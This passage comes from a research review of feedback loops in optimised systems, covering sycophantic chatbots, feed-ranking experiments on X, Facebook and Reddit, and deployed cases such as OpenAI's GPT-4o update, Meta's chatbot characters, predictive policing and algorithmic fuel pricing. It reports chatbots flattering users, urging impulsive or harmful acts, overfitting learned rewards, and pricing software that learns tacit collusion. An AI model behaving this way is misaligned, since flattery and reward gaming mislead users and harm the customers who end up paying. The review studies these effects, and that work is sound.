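The trials do not establish whether chatbots gain approval by changing people. Users might rate a chatbot highly because flattery is pleasant, with their greater self-confidence a side effect, or they might think the advice was better because they had become surer of themselves. Ibrahim and colleagues' data favour the first explanation. Feeling understood statistically accounted for 59% of the shift towards asking the chatbot for advice, while greater certainty did not account for the shift. If the first explanation is right, shortening the horizon would do little to prevent sycophancy, because flattery, like clickbait, is rewarded immediately.

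There is little evidence so far that flattery makes people easier to please later. Over the three weeks, users of the sycophantic chatbot felt increasingly understood by it, and this feeling grew faster than it did among users of the neutral one. But their mood and certainty after each conversation stayed level or declined slightly. Lower satisfaction with friends might make a chatbot look better by comparison, but the trial didn't test whether this raises the chatbot's later ratings.

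### How well simulated users stand in for real ones

No experiment has trained a chatbot on real users' approval over repeated rounds while measuring how those users change. Williams and colleagues considered this too costly and, in their settings, possibly unethical. All their evidence for the most harmful behaviour comes from simulated users, whose weaknesses they had written into the instructions.

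Simulated users differ from real ones in ways that affect approval. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators with 451 people on the same tasks and found that the simulated users were too cooperative and gave more positive feedback than the people did. Kirk and colleagues had GPT-4o play each of their 530 participants. The simulation reproduced the overall ranking of the models but predicted individual judgements far less accurately than people's own repeated answers did. The simulated participants were also much more alike than the real ones.

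How people respond to disagreement is the reaction that matters most for sycophancy. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (Huang, 2026) uses real ChatGPT conversations in which the chatbot had either challenged or endorsed a user's belief. Among users who replied, 20.5% pushed back after a challenge and 8.2% after an endorsement. A simulator based on a GPT model pushed back 27.1% of the time in both cases. It objected mainly when the chatbot was wrong, even if the chatbot was agreeing with the opinion the simulated user was supposed to hold. Simulators based on two Claude models reacted to disagreement much as people did, but pushed back far more often overall.

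Pushback is not a rating, but if ratings followed the same pattern, training against the GPT simulator would understate how much a chatbot gains by agreeing. Williams and colleagues' experiments could instead overstate the gain from harmful replies, because the researchers designed their vulnerable users to reward them. The experiments show what training does when such users exist, but not how common they are. Their frequency matters less given the 2% result, since a small minority is enough to produce the effect. It remains unknown, though, because the trials with real people tested approval of ordinary flattery, not of encouragement to steal or take drugs.

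### From weeks to years

Three weeks is long enough to show that some effects outlast a single conversation, but too short to reveal much about their eventual size. The shift towards asking the chatbot for advice appeared early and then persisted, which is consistent with an effect that levels off. It can't keep growing at the same rate, because 0.37 points every three weeks would add up to more than six points in a year, and the scale is only six points wide. But the growing sense of being understood had not levelled off by the end. Ibrahim and colleagues leave open whether the effects would grow or settle over months or years.

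Other long trials have not lasted much longer. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) describes one in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. Changes in friendships or in how people handle conflict may take longer than that to appear.

The three-week trial also left out two features of commercial use. Its chatbots kept no memory of earlier conversations, whereas many current products store information about their users and can adapt to them. The chatbots also stayed the same throughout the trial, whereas a company that regularly retrains on user ratings changes its chatbot while users are themselves being changed by it.

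## Field experiments on social media feeds

Researchers can run randomised experiments on real social media feeds without a platform's help, because some platforms let users choose between feeds and a browser extension can rearrange posts before the user sees them. The experiments below took place in the United States and mostly measured political attitudes, especially *affective polarization*, the gap between how warmly people feel towards their own party and how warmly they feel towards the other one.

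### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In 2023, X offered two feeds. The chronological feed showed posts from accounts the user followed, newest first. The algorithmic feed, which was the default, reordered those posts, hid some and added posts from other accounts. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, randomly assigned users to one of the feeds and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks. Of the 4,965 people who finished, 1,206 had been using the chronological feed beforehand and 3,759 the algorithmic one, so the researchers could separately measure the effects of switching the algorithm on and switching it off. The table gives both effects in standard deviations.

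| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06, not significant |
| Conservative policy priorities | +0.11 | +0.04, not significant |
| Belief that investigating Donald Trump was unacceptable | +0.08 | 0.00, not significant |
| Pro-Kremlin views on the war in Ukraine | +0.12 | +0.01, not significant |
| All views on policy and current news | +0.12 | +0.02, not significant |
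| Partisanship and affective polarization | 0.00, not significant | 0.00, not significant |

Among people who had been on the chronological feed, 25% of those who switched to the algorithmic feed called the criminal investigations of Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed. People who switched from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one kept their views.

Some participants also ran a browser extension that recorded the first 100 posts in each of their feeds. Posts in the algorithmic feed had, on average, nearly five times as many likes as those in the chronological feed. The algorithmic feed had a smaller share of posts from news organisations (11%, against 27% in the chronological feed), and larger shares of posts from political activists (27%, against about 21%) and of conservative posts (17.1%, against 14.6%).

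The algorithm also affected whom people followed. Among those who switched it on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. As a result, their chronological feeds contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts. Gauthier and colleagues explain that switching the algorithm off had no effect because people kept following the accounts it had led them to. The chronological feed is therefore a poor inaction baseline for anyone who has already used the algorithm.

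The evidence for this explanation is weaker than for the main effect. Only 556 of the former chronological users let the researchers see whom they followed. The researchers also did not assign people's starting feeds. Those who had chosen the chronological feed were slightly older, better educated and more active on X. Adjusting for such differences did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues accept that unmeasured traits, such as a desire for control, might contribute to it. A stronger test would be to switch the algorithm on for a group of chronological users and later switch it off for half of them.

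The shift in opinion came mainly from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views barely changed. The feed steered opinion in the broad sense, but the shift may be only a side effect of promoting activists who attract likes and replies.

### The Meta studies of 2020

Earlier experiments had suggested that feed algorithms have little political effect. During the 2020 election, academics working with Meta ran several experiments on Facebook and Instagram. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) moved consenting users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one. These users spent much less time on the platforms and saw more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, they also saw less uncivil content. Their political attitudes and polarization did not detectably change.

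Nyhan, Settle and colleagues (2023), in *Like-minded sources on Facebook are prevalent but not polarizing*, showed users less content from sources that shared their politics, which also had no effect on polarization. Experiments that removed reshared posts or political advertisements had similar results. Garcia (2023), in *Influence of Facebook algorithms on political polarization tested*, concluded that the project showed the limits of changing feeds to reduce polarization.

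Gauthier and colleagues interpret the result differently, because the chronological-feed experiment switched off an algorithm that people had already been using. On X, switching the algorithm off had no political effect either, even though switching it on did. Experiments in which people left a platform fit this interpretation, because leaving also cuts people off from the accounts they follow. Quitting Facebook in 2018 reduced political polarization. Quitting before the 2020 election appeared to reduce votes for Trump, although that result missed the significance threshold the researchers had set in advance.

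This reading can explain why the Meta experiments found no effect on political opinions, but not why they found none on affective polarization, which did not change on X even when the algorithm was switched on. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that feelings about the parties are too rigid to change in a few weeks. The Meta results may have other explanations. X is a more political platform, and its algorithm may reflect its owner's preferences. The chronological feed on Facebook showed users more untrustworthy content but less incivility, and the effects of these two changes may have cancelled out. Platforms can also change their algorithms during a study without telling the researchers.

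### What users engage with and what they say they want

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared Twitter's (now X's) ranking with what users said they wanted to see. In February 2023, they collected the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown each of 806 users and the ten most recent tweets from accounts that user followed. The users rated every tweet without knowing which set it came from.

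The tweets Twitter's algorithm selected expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) than the most recent tweets. Users felt worse about the other side after reading the algorithm's selection. They rated its tweets slightly higher overall than the most recent ones, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets lower, by 0.18. Twitter's tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, so for political content at least, engagement was a poor proxy for what users said they wanted.

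Milli and colleagues then built a third feed for each user from the ten tweets the user had rated highest, out of about twenty. This feed was happier, less angry and less partisan than the algorithm's, but it was less partisan almost entirely because it left out tweets from the other side. It contained less hostility towards the user's own side, but about as much towards the other side. Breaking ties in the ratings in favour of less hostile tweets reduced hostility without increasing the share of tweets from the user's own side. A platform choosing from thousands of tweets might also find civil ones from the other side that the user would welcome.

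The gap is larger when researchers ask people about their values instead of individual posts. In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) asked 715 X users how much they cared about 19 basic values, such as caring for others, tradition and personal achievement. They used a language model to identify which of these each post expressed. On a scale from −1 to 1, the correlation between users' own values and those in posts from accounts they followed was 0.30. The correlation between users' own values and those the algorithm promoted within those posts was −0.15.

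Replies may explain part of the difference. Users mostly liked and reposted content that matched their values, but Democrats replied slightly more often to content that conflicted with theirs. X's ranker weighted replies heavily at the time, so arguing with a post might have led it to show the user more posts like that one. Epstein and colleagues call this a possible feedback loop that still needs a causal test. Their engagement data come from only 149 people.

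### Moving hostile posts up or down

In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues changed users' feeds based on the content of posts, regardless of who wrote them. *Science* published a version of the study in 2025. In the summer of 2024, 1,256 X users installed a browser extension that sent their feed to a server each time they opened it. A language model checked each political post for eight warning signs, including hostility towards the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across parties. Posts with at least four of these signs counted as hostile.

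The experiment lasted ten days, with no changes during the first three. The researchers then moved hostile posts far down the feed for one group and inserted extra ones for another. They compared each group with its own control group.

| | Fewer hostile posts | More hostile posts |
|---|---|---|
| Participants, including controls | 727 | 529 |
| Change in exposure to hostile posts | −91% | +23% |
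| Warmth towards the other party, 0 to 100 | +2.1 degrees | −2.5 degrees |
| 95% confidence interval | +0.2 to +4.1 | −4.8 to −0.2 |
| Anger while using the feed, 0 to 100 | −5.1 points | +5.1 points |

Unlike the Meta studies, this experiment changed how people felt about the other party. By a common comparison, a change of 2 degrees equals about three years of the long-term rise in American polarization. The confidence intervals nearly reach zero, but the two experiments moved feelings in opposite directions, as expected. The effects on anger and sadness did not appear in the survey after the experiment, so they were probably short-lived. Piccardi and colleagues did not test whether the change in warmth lasted beyond the following day.

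Changing how many hostile posts people saw had no significant effect on time spent, likes or reposts. This is weak evidence that a platform could show fewer hostile posts without losing engagement. People who saw more hostile posts reposted 1.07% of what they viewed, compared with 0.52% in their control group. People who saw fewer hostile posts reposted 0.46%, compared with 0.74% in their control group. These differences could be due to chance, but they suggest that hostility may increase engagement.

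### Five rankers on three platforms

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge was a competition to design feed algorithms that improve social outcomes. Between September 2024 and February 2025, Stray, Baker and colleagues tested three winning entries and two rankers of their own with 9,386 participants on Facebook, X and Reddit (*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, 2026). The organisers and judges chose reduced polarization as the main goal, though people disagree about who should make such choices.

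Several of the rankers draw on *bridging-based ranking*, which favours posts that appeal to people who usually disagree. The Diverse Approval ranker, for example, had a language model rate how valuable the average Democrat and the average Republican would find each post, from 1 to 5. It used the lower rating as the post's score. A post rated 5 for one party and 1 for the other scored 1, while a post rated 3 for both scored 3, even though both averaged 3. X uses a similar idea in Community Notes, which adds context to misleading posts.

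In the table, polarization and user experience are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks results that are significant at the 5% level.

| Ranker | What it did | Affective polarization | User experience | Minutes a day on X |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moved up posts and comments that showed qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and moved down insults and expressions of moral outrage | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
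| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties' supporters | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| Add News | Added posts from 95 reliable news outlets across the political spectrum | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| All five, as published | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

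All five rankers appeared to reduce polarization, but the experiment was too small to show which worked best. Diverse Approval, the purest example of bridging-based ranking, had the smallest estimated effect. The study is therefore better evidence for changing the tone of a feed or adding news than for ranking by approval across party lines. Stray and colleagues had not systematically checked whether the language model's ratings matched what real Democrats and Republicans valued.

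The overall reduction is close to the limit of what the experiment could detect, with a 95% confidence interval from about −0.05 to just below zero. The gap in warmth between the parties shrank by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40, but that result on its own is not significant at the 5% level. The study had ten primary outcomes. If they were independent and none had changed, there would be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The polarization result therefore needs to be replicated, although its agreement with Piccardi and colleagues' experiment makes it more believable.

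The published figures for time spent show a fall of 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook, a fall of 0.20 on Reddit, and a rise of 0.32 on X. The rise on X is roughly 11%, because participants used each platform on a computer for only a few minutes a day on average. These figures seem to describe two rankers rather than five, since they almost exactly match the results for the first two alone. The simple average of all five rankers' separate results on X is a rise of only 0.13 minutes, because Diverse Approval reduced time there by half a minute. The published figures still show that some changes meant to reduce hostility can increase use of a platform, which would be surprising if X's own ranker were already maximizing time spent.

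The user-experience index measured whether people said they had made meaningful connections, learned something useful, or seen things that upset them or seemed bad for the world. It fell most with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, possibly because political news is unpleasant or because the added posts came from accounts people had not chosen to follow. Add News had one of the largest effects on polarization, but also the largest fall in user experience. A designer who combined polarization and user experience in one reward would have to decide how much worse an experience to accept for a given reduction in polarization.

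The rankers had no significant overall effect on wellbeing, empathy for the other side, support for political violence, beliefs about the other side's support for violence, or knowledge of the news. Even Add News, a ranker meant to inform people, did not improve participants' scores on questions about recent headlines. Trust in other people, a secondary measure, rose slightly.

### Filtering out toxic posts

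A content filter had a harmful side effect even though it seemed obviously good for its users. In *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health*, Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues (2026) gave people a browser extension that hid toxic posts and comments on Facebook, X and Reddit. A post counted as toxic if a classifier predicted that at least a third of human raters would call it rude, disrespectful or likely to drive someone out of a discussion. They analysed 664 people over six weeks, some during the 2024 election campaign and the rest in 2025.

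Symptoms of anxiety and depression rose by 0.15 standard deviations, or 0.7 points out of 21 for anxiety and about 1 point out of 27 for depression on the usual clinical scales. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Hiding the same amount of content at random for some people in the control group did not affect their symptoms, so the harm did not come from gaps in the feed.

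Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the most likely explanation is loneliness, which rose by 0.34 standard deviations. Rude posts often come from friends or political allies, and hiding them also hides what those people are talking about. The effect was larger for people whose feeds contained more posts from ordinary personal accounts, and close to zero for those who mainly used Reddit, where people connect over topics more than friendships. The filter also made people think less well of themselves compared with others, perhaps because they saw fewer people behaving badly. The researchers added the loneliness questions partway through the study, so those results come from fewer people.

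The result appears to conflict with the other experiments. Piccardi and colleagues found that people felt less angry and sad when they saw fewer hostile posts. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the ranker that moved toxic posts down had no effect on wellbeing. But the interventions differed, because users can still scroll to a post that has been moved down a feed, but can't see one that has been hidden. Piccardi and colleagues also targeted only political hostility, and the Challenge measured general wellbeing instead of clinical symptoms. One trial of 664 people isn't enough to determine which difference matters. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that platforms could label toxic posts and let users decide whether to open them, or moderate posts from friends more lightly than posts from influencers and institutions.

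### How much the trials can detect

These effects are all small for any one person. With a reduction of 0.027 standard deviations, a random user of the new rankers would be less polarized than a random user of the ordinary feed about 51% of the time. For the 0.12 shift in opinion on X, the figure is 53%. Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* compares the 1.5-degree reduction with an average of 5.4 degrees from one-off treatments, such as a conversation or a video. Those treatments' effects wear off, but a platform can keep a ranking change running for everyone.

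It is less clear that the Challenge measured a settled, long-run effect. Stray and colleagues suspect it did, because users usually adjust to a ranking change within about three months. But the rankers started between early September and late October, and the polarization figure combines surveys from the week before the November election and from mid-January. Some participants therefore answered only a few weeks after their ranker started.

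The extensions worked only on computers, although most people use social media mainly on their phones. Participants in the Challenge averaged about 8.5 minutes a day on the three platforms in the tracked browsers. Those in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment, who had agreed to use X every day and only on the web, averaged 44 minutes. This difference may be one reason the longer study did not find a larger effect. If effects grow in proportion to exposure, which nobody has tested, the full effect on a person who does half their scrolling on a phone would be twice the measured one.

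Many participants also dropped out:

| Experiment | Started | Analysed |
|---|---|---|
| Gauthier and colleagues | 6,043 | 4,965 |
| Piccardi and colleagues | 1,662 | 1,256 |
| Stray and colleagues | 17,095 | 9,386, of whom 3,739 or fewer answered the last survey |
| Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues | 1,394 | 664 |

Dropout would bias the comparisons if the new feeds drove away different kinds of people than the ordinary feeds did. For example, a ranker would appear to reduce polarization if it made the most partisan users leave. None of the research teams found signs of uneven dropout, and Stray and colleagues checked for it using people's initial polarization and demographic details. It is still unclear how widely the results apply. Stray and colleagues had to contact more than 250,000 people to find their sample, and people who keep a research extension on their computer for months may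 not react like other users.

### When authors and networks adapt

Fewer than 7,000 people used the Challenge's new rankers, so post authors had no reason to write differently. The participants' friends were also still using the ordinary feeds. A trial like this can measure how a person reacts to a different selection of existing posts, but not what would happen if a whole platform changed its ranking and authors competed for a different reward.

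The same limitation affects comparisons with a chronological feed. If users have learned to write angrier posts because the algorithm promotes them, those posts appear in the chronological feed too. Milli and colleagues point out that their audit could therefore understate the algorithm's long-term effect.

Stray and colleagues expect a platform-wide change to reduce polarization more than their trial did, because less polarized people would share less polarizing material, and journalists and politicians would have a reason to write posts that the new rankers favour. Authors do respond to ranking changes, as some did after Facebook's in 2018, but they may write whatever scores well rather than what the ranker was meant to reward. The researchers had planned to reward nuance, for instance, but dropped that classifier because its scores depended mostly on a comment's length. If a platform had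 adopted it, authors could have gained readers just by writing longer comments. Nobody tried to exploit the other classifiers during the trial, so it is unknown how accurate they would be if authors did.

Members of the team are now building open-source ranking software for Bluesky and related apps, where users will choose among such rankers. This could show whether people keep using these rankers without being paid. The effect on polarization will be harder to measure, because people who choose a bridging feed probably differ from those who don't. To measure how authors and networks respond, a platform would need to randomly assign whole communities with few connections between them to different rankers, and follow them long enough for authors to adapt.

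## Records of deployed systems

Records of deployed systems capture some of the adaptation by authors and competitors that small trials miss. But they usually lack a comparison group, and many come from companies with an interest in how the story looks. The records for these six cases differ in kind:

| Case | What the system was built to raise | Main kind of record |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, April 2025 | Several signals, including users' thumbs-up clicks | Company account |
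| Meta's chatbot characters | Engagement, through a model of annotators' preferences | Company account with live tests |
| Facebook's feed, 2018 | Points for comments, reshares and reactions | Leaked documents |
| YouTube's recommendations | Viewing time instead of clicks | Company accounts |
| Predictive policing | Accuracy in forecasting recorded crime | Simulations on real records |
| German fuel stations | Profit | Observational study |

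### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

OpenAI trains ChatGPT on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, safe and popular with users. An April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model added a signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks from ChatGPT users, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the updated chatbot flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

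Two changes that are harmless alone can cause harm together, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main signal and 0.5 on users' clicks, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If clicks get a weight of 0.3 and the main signal 0.7, the honest reply still scores higher overall, by 0.71 to 0.69. Now suppose memory makes the flattery more personal, which raises its click score to 1. This has no effect if clicks have no weight, but with the weights above, the flattering reply scores higher, by 0.72 to 0.71.

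OpenAI had no pre-launch test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the updated model in a live test liked it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched it because of the users' response. The live test was poorly suited to catching sycophancy because it relied on much the same kind of approval that the update had begun to reward.

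The company released the update on 24 and 25 April and had decided by Sunday the 27th that the chatbot's behaviour was unacceptable. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. The restoration took about a day. The company also promised to test for sycophancy and to block future launches over it, even when live tests look good.

OpenAI first blamed GPT‑4o's sycophancy on too much focus on short-term feedback, and planned to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction (*Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*). This should discourage flattery that users later regret, but it would not discourage the assistant in Carroll and colleagues' example, which left Alice satisfied by soothing her worries about her diet.

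OpenAI has little reason to invent a mistake of this kind, so its account of the sequence of events is probably reliable. Its causal explanation is less certain. OpenAI called the explanation an early assessment and published neither the weights nor a comparison of models trained with and without the thumbs signal. The explanation is plausible, though, because people in trials rated flattering replies more highly. Nobody has reported how those few days affected ChatGPT's users, who numbered about 500 million a week.

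### Meta's chatbot characters

Meta set out to maximise engagement with the AI characters that people talk to on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. *CharacterFlywheel* covers 15 versions of the underlying model, eight of them deployed after the public launch in July 2024. Meta trained the main reward model on comparisons by paid annotators, who judged how engaging the replies were. It also trained models to predict user actions, such as giving a thumbs-up or continuing the conversation within ten minutes.

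Predicted thumbs-up and continuation largely agreed with the annotators' preferences. Meta's engineers nevertheless judged the user signals unfit for direct optimisation, because of four biases:

- **Delayed feedback.** Users often skip the thumbs-up when a chatbot asks a clarifying question and click it on the final answer, so the signal favours long answers over useful questions.
- **Ending bias.** Users tend to click at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common, so the signal rewards sycophancy.
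- **Uneven ratios.** The balance of positive and negative clicks differs between activities, such as romantic role-play and image generation. A model can predict the clicks by recognising the activity, without judging the reply.
- **Confounding context.** The predictions depend too much on the user's mood in earlier turns and too little on the latest reply.

Training pushed a learned reward too far in version 12 of Meta's chatbot. Meta tracks how often a reward model scores a new version's replies above the old version's. For successful versions, this win rate was usually between 50% and 65%. For version 12 it was 70.7% on user traffic but only 43.7% on internal traffic, and the chatbot also used far more emojis. In the live test, engagement breadth (how regularly users engaged) rose by just 0.05%, and engagement depth (the amount of activity among those who engaged at all) fell by 2.9%.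 Version 11 had raised breadth by 4.47% and depth by 18.2%.

Meta's engineers concluded that the model had overfitted to the traffic used to train the reward. They began treating a win rate above 65% as a warning, and now use the predicted thumbs-up and continuation signals only to help choose among sample replies for training. The next three versions raised engagement again.

This record is stronger than OpenAI's because it includes live tests. Meta randomly assigned users to the old or new version, typically 10% of traffic to each, and compared the two groups for seven days. The tests show that most updates raised engagement within a week, but they can't explain why version 12 failed, since the versions differed in several ways at once.

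They also don't show whether users benefited. Meta found user signals unreliable as a measure of reply quality, but engagement remained the goal. Its training optimises one reply at a time, while the live tests favour versions that keep people active for a week. Krueger and colleagues' unit tests showed that selecting between versions in this way can make short-sighted learners pursue later rewards. A chatbot that made users more dependent within a few days could do well in the live tests, although *CharacterFlywheel* contains no evidence that any version had this effect.

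### Facebook's "meaningful social interactions"

In *Facebook Recently Announced a Major Update to News Feed; Here’s What’s Changing*, Mosseri (2018) presented Facebook's new ranking as a shift towards connecting with people and away from consuming media in isolation. Metz, who examined internal documents for CNN Business, also found a more commercial motive. Users were commenting, liking and resharing less in late 2017, and that December the company quickly planned a new metric called "meaningful social interactions".

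*Facebook Tried to Make Its Platform a Healthier Place* (Hagey and Horwitz, 2021) reports that Facebook's metric gave one point for a like, five for an emoji reaction or a reshare without text, and 30 for a significant comment, message or reshare. Multipliers then adjusted the points for the relationship between the people involved. Before this adjustment, four significant comments scored more than 100 likes, even if all four comments were angry.

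Facebook got much of what it wanted. In August 2018 tests, users spent less time on the platform, as the company had predicted, but comments declined more slowly and the number of daily users mostly improved. Posts shared by close connections were also more trustworthy, and users found them more meaningful. But in surveys that summer, many users told Facebook their feeds had become worse.

Authors also adapted to the ranking. Jonah Peretti, the head of BuzzFeed, wrote to Facebook that his staff felt pressure to make bad content or fall behind. One divisive BuzzFeed post about white people had drawn 16,000 comments, many attacking BuzzFeed or arguing about race. In Poland, one party's social media team estimated that the new algorithm had shifted its posts from an even mix of positive and negative to 80% negative. Spanish parties told Facebook's researchers that harsh attacks on opponents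 got the most engagement. Some European parties said they had changed policy positions to do better on the platform. This is exogenous feedback, since the ranking changed the supply of posts it selected from.

Facebook's data scientists traced part of the problem to a term that raised a post's rank if people further down a chain of reshares were likely to comment on it or share it. In early tests, reducing this term for civic and health information also reduced the spread of false content, and Facebook made that change in spring 2020. Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive, was unwilling to extend it if it would materially reduce the interaction metric. In August 2021, the company announced wider tests that gave less weight to the chance that someone would comment on or share political content.

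The documents are valuable because employees wrote them for colleagues rather than the public. But journalists and their source chose which ones to use, and some of the claims in them are better supported than others. The tests of the reshare term are the best evidence of causation. The claims about political parties depend on what Facebook heard from the parties, which had an obvious reason to blame an algorithm for their own attacks. BuzzFeed also had a financial interest, because it had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of 2018.

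The security firm Constella Intelligence found that insults and threats on Spanish political pages rose by 43% over 15 months. That period began with the clashes over Catalan independence in autumn 2017, before Facebook's new ranking, so the conflict may explain much of the rise. A Facebook spokesman replied that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before such platforms existed. This is true of the overall trend, but his reply doesn't address Facebook's own finding that publishers and parties were adapting to the new ranking.

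### YouTube's longer horizons

YouTube's early recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click. Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016), three Google engineers, explain in *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* that ranking by click rate often promotes deceptive videos that viewers don't finish. YouTube therefore began rewarding viewing time in 2012. In *On YouTube's recommendation system* (2021), Cristos Goodrow, a vice president of engineering at YouTube, writes that views immediately fell by 20%. The company later added surveys asking viewers to rate videos they had watched.

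A reward based on viewing time instead of clicks still counts only what happens up to the end of the video. *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie et al., 2019) describes a recommender that also credits a recommendation with engagement after the chosen video. In a live test on YouTube, it produced more engagement than a recommender that counted only the immediate response.

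These accounts agree with Carroll and colleagues' clickbait example, in which a recommender with a longer horizon has more reason to avoid disappointing people. However, they come from YouTube and its parent company. The drop in views is also weak evidence of less clickbait, because a system that no longer rewards clicks would probably get fewer of them anyway. The recommender could also have raised engagement in the later test by building compulsive habits. Distinguishing compulsion from satisfaction would require tracking the same viewers long enough to learn whether they came to regret the time they spent, and YouTube has published no such study.

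### Predictive policing

Police forces have used software to forecast where crimes will happen and to send patrols there. The software learns to predict crime records, which are a proxy for crime. Officers record some crimes only because they are present to see them, so patrols help produce the data used to direct later patrols.

Suppose two districts have equal amounts of crime, but old records list 60 crimes in district A and 40 in district B. The police have ten patrols, and each records five crimes a month wherever it goes. If they divide the patrols in proportion to past records, six go to A and record 30 crimes, and four go to B and record 20. The new records again show 50% more crime in A, so each month's data appear to confirm that A has more crime. The table compares this rule with two others after a year (all figures are invented).

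| How the police send patrols | Patrols in A in month 12 | A's share of all records after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to past records | 6 | 60% |
| All to the district with more records | 10 | 94% |
| In proportion to crimes recorded per patrol, after a first month split 6 to 4 | 5 | 52% |

The third rule works because it divides each district's new records by the number of patrols that produced them. In the first month this gives 30/6 = 5 for A and 20/4 = 5 for B. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2018) proposes a correction on the same principle, which gives less weight to crimes found where the police were already likely to look.

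They also prove that if district A has even slightly more crime than district B, sending patrols at random in proportion to past records eventually concentrates all of them in A, though this can take a very long time. If the districts start with equal records and each patrol in A finds 10% more crime than a patrol in B, A will have only about two-thirds of the records when B's records have grown a thousandfold. Sending every patrol to the top-ranked district produces the same concentration in a month. Crimes reported by residents weaken this feedback loop but do not remove it.

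Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To Predict and Serve?*, simulated the loop using real police records. They ran a published version of PredPol, a commercial forecasting program, on drug crimes recorded by police in Oakland, California, which had not deployed the program. Survey-based estimates suggested that drug use was spread fairly evenly across the city, but the recorded crimes were concentrated in a few largely Black and poorer areas. The program would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents. Lum and Isaac then assumed that police would record 20% more crime wherever the program sent patrols. When they added this to the data, the program forecast even more crime in those places.

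There is less evidence from actual use. In *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, Brantingham, Valasek and Mohler (2018) analysed a randomised trial in Los Angeles and found no significant difference in the racial makeup of arrests between patrols guided by an algorithm and those guided by human analysts. Two of the three had helped to found PredPol, a predictive policing company. Both the algorithm and the analysts relied on past crime records, so the comparison can't show whether both were repeating old errors. The trial mainly concerned burglary and car crime, which victims usually report, whereas drug offences mostly enter the records when officers find them. Los Angeles stopped using PredPol in 2020, citing cost.

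### Fuel prices in Germany

A pricing program changes its surroundings when competitors respond to its prices. Software that automatically sets fuel prices to increase profit became widely available to German stations in about 2017. *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition* (Assad, Clark and colleagues, 2020) studied what happened to margins, the gap between a station's price and its wholesale cost.

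German stations must report every price change to a public authority, but these reports don't show which stations used the software. The researchers inferred adoption from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster responses to rivals. Margins rose by an average of 9% at adopting stations that had local competitors, and did not rise at those with none. In areas with exactly two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software, but rose by 28% when both did. The increase began about a year after both had adopted.

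An invented example suggests a mechanism. Two stations each earn 100 euros a day. If one undercuts the other, it earns 120 a day until its rival matches the price, and then both earn 80. Over ten days, undercutting a rival that takes a week to respond gains 7 × 20 = 140 euros and then loses 3 × 20 = 60. Against software that responds within an hour, the gain almost disappears and the loss lasts nearly the whole ten days. Two fast programs can therefore keep prices high without communicating, while a fast program facing a slow rival still has a reason to undercut. As in Krueger and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, cooperation brings a later reward, but here customers pay for it through higher prices.

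The delay of about a year fits the idea that the programs had to learn not to undercut. It doesn't prove this, because the researchers could not observe the software's rules, and some stations labelled as adopters may not have used the software. Stations that adopted may also have differed from those that didn't. To reduce this problem, the researchers used each brand's overall adoption rate to predict which of its stations would adopt, since a head office's decision depends less on conditions at any one station. This makes the result more credible than a simple before-and-after comparison. Regulators have no easy remedy, because competition law mainly forbids agreements between firms, and programs can learn to match each other's prices without an agreement.

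### Court findings on feeds

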